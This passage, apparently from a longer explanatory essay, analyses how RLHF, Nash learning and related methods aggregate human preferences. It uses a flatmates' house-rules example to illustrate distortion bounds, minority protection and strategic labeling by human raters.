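The package with no rules wins at *b* = 3 and the package with all five wins at *b* = 6, the same results as when strengths of preference are added up. Anna's intensity counts for more here than in a single comparison. At *b* = 6 she prefers every package with her silence rule to every package without it, so adding that rule moves a package up past many others in her ranking. In the other flatmates' rankings, it moves the package down past fewer.

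This depends on which answers people compare. Suppose the only choices are no rules, all five rules, and every rule except Ella's. At *b* = 6, the four-rule package has the highest Borda score, at 62% to 60% for all five. If someone adds a paraphrase of the "no rules" answer, all five rules move ahead by 67% to 65%, because they beat "no rules" more easily than the four-rule package does. Ella then gets her rule. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbors, though somebody has to decide which answers count as close.

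The other steps of training can reduce a minority's influence further. Some developers record only the majority's choice for each pair of answers, which removes the information about intensity. The final adjustment can also magnify small differences. People chose silence 41% of the time, but if the chatbot starts out equally likely to recommend silence or no rule, training with a weak penalty for changing its behavior could cut its recommendations of silence from 50% to 3%.

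### How much welfare the training can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked whether pooled choices at least lead to high average welfare. This is the utilitarian standard, which *The Sign Estimator* (2025) also adopts for training on mixed preferences, citing Harsanyi's theorem. A method's *distortion* is

best achievable average welfare ÷ average welfare the method achieves

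in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 3 means that the method can end up with a third of what was possible.

In the choice about silence, if each person's worse outcome counts as zero, adopting the rule is worth 6 to Anna and rejecting it is worth 1 to each of the other four people. Rejecting it therefore yields a total of 4, while adopting it would yield 6, a ratio of 1.5. If the rule were worth 100 to Anna (*b* = 100), it would still lose, and the ratio would be 25.

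Gölz and colleagues put everyone's welfare on a scale from 0 to 1 and use *β* for how strongly it affects choices. A person with the largest possible preference has an advantage of *β* in the Bradley–Terry formula. They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(*β*/2) × (1 + e^(−*β*))/(1 − e^(−*β*))

This is about 3 at *β* = 6 and close to *β*/2 for larger values.

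The proof uses a population much like the flat, in which a small minority badly wants one answer and everyone else mildly prefers the others. Suppose 31.7% of a large group are like Anna at *b* = 6 and the rest lose 1 from her rule. The pooled rate is 50%, although the supporters' total gains are 2.8 times the opponents' total losses. The choices look the same as they would if everyone were indifferent, so no method can use them to find the better answer.

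| Method | Distortion if the system can change freely | Distortion if it must stay close to its starting behavior |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | At least about *β*, at most a multiple of *β*² | Can grow exponentially with *β* |
| Nash learning | About *β*/2 | About *β*/2 |

The results for RLHF also apply to *direct preference optimization*, a popular method that trains the system on people's choices without a separate reward model.

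*Nash learning from human feedback* also works without scores. It looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat more than half the time. Its distortion equals the lower bound, so no method that uses one comparison per person can have a better guarantee.

Despite its worst-case guarantee, Nash learning isn't the best method in every case. It also rejects the silence rule, because people choose no rule 59% of the time. At *b* = 6, people's choices among the 32 packages form a cycle, because they choose all five rules over none but prefer dropping any single rule from a package to keeping it. Nash learning therefore chooses at random, recommending three rules 72% of the time, two rules 21% and all five 8%. The flat's total gain averages 5.9, compared with 10 for the Borda count. Nash learning's one advantage here is that its result doesn't depend on how often people compare each pair.

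That advantage explains the exponential losses in the table. Suppose *β* = 10 and there are three answers. Most people get 1 from answer C, 0.1 from A and nothing from B. Two people in 10,000 get 1 from B and nothing from the others. C appears in the comparisons 25,000 times as often as A or B, so the scores of A and B depend almost entirely on how they do against C. Most people nearly always choose C over either one, so their preference for A over B barely affects their scores. The minority always chooses B over C, which is enough to give B a higher score than A.

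None of this would matter if the system could recommend C. But if it almost never recommended C before training and has to stay close to its starting behavior, training pushes it towards B, which gives the average person 1/500 of the welfare that A does. In this case the ceiling on intensity favors the small group, because it hides what the majority wants.

### Whether RLHF is "a decent utilitarian aligner"

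The example works only if one answer dominates the comparisons but the system almost never gives it. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch causes the exponential losses and that RLHF is otherwise "a decent utilitarian aligner".

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* measures the mismatch by a number *B*, an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the system's output before training. In a typical case, distortion grows roughly in proportion to *β* × *B*. Because *B* is logarithmic, even an answer that is a million times as common in the comparisons as in the output contributes only about 14. With no mismatch, RLHF's distortion is at most a constant multiple of *β*, and no method can improve on that except by lowering the constant. The paper concludes that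 diverse preferences alone don't usually make RLHF break down.

The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Gölz and colleagues said they didn't know RLHF's distortion when the comparisons match the system's own output. Oko and colleagues answer that question for a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the scores can be.

Which result is more relevant depends on where the comparisons come from. A developer is close to the favorable case if it draws both answers from the system it is about to train, but may not be if it reuses comparisons of another system's answers.

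The favorable case still doesn't help Anna. Even an optimal method can have distortion that grows with *β*, and the silence rule loses at 41% even if the comparisons match the system's output perfectly. Both papers also assume the Bradley–Terry model and judge a method by average welfare, so a method can score well while always disappointing the same small group.

### Protecting minorities

Developers who want to protect such groups need more information from each person. If half the choices favor each answer, everyone may be indifferent, or people may be split between two passionate camps. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out what types of people there are and how common each type is. Asking people to pick the best of three answers also reveals more,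 and measuring how long they take to choose can too.

With that information, a developer can aim for something other than average welfare. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compares the average with the product of all parties' welfare and with the welfare of the worst-off party. *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) aims for changes that benefit every user. If the flat starts with no rules, both the worst-off standard and the every-user standard lead it to adopt all five rules at *b* = 6 and none at *b* = 3. Once Finn moves in, neither standard allows any rule, because he loses from each one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that some links between such methods and social choice theory rest on preprints and aren't settled practice.

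Another approach is to give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the best possible distortion guarantee to every group on a list drawn up in advance, even when the groups overlap. When nearly all members of a group share a favorite answer that the system can give, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

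This suits coffee recommendations better than house rules, because the flatmates have to share the rules. The system must also be able to recognize the groups, but a single-issue member may look like everyone else until her issue comes up.

A system could instead recommend each view in proportion to the share of people who hold it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show that a system can match the population overall while misrepresenting the groups within it. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group want option A. A system that swaps the two groups' figures still recommends A half the time overall, which matches the population's 50% support.

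### Strategic labeling

Honest people reveal the intensity of their preferences by how often they choose the answer they like less. Anyone can gain influence by always choosing the answer they prefer. Anna gains almost nothing from this at *b* = 6, because she already chooses silence 99.8% of the time, but her mild opponents gain much more. When each of them loses only 0.1 from the rule, it wins with 58% of the choices if everyone is honest. If one opponent always votes against the rule, its share falls to 48% and it loses. If everyone always chooses the answer they prefer, its share is 20%, and pooled training becomes a majority vote.

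With packages, Anna can manipulate the result too. At *b* = 3, honest choices among the 32 packages lead to "no rules". But Anna could always pick a package with her rule over one without it, and otherwise the one with fewer rules, except that she never picks "no rules". If the others are honest, the package with only the silence rule then has the highest Borda score, at 54%. Anna gains 3 and everyone else loses 1. To plan this, she has to know roughly what the others will choose. Among thousands of participants, one person would have little effect, but a campaign group that recruited many of them could have a larger one.

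*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes strategy-proof alternatives. One is to vote separately on each decision the system will face, which in the flat example is issue-by-issue majority voting again. The paper also discusses the *Median-of-MLEs*, an approximately strategy-proof method by Kleine Buening and colleagues. As its name suggests, this method takes a median of estimated preferences, and the median flatmate mildly opposes every rule.

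*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) lists strategic manipulation among the field's unsolved problems. Border and Jordan's theorem suggests that a complete solution will be hard to find for groups like the flat, because under its assumptions no strategy-proof rule can take intensity into account.
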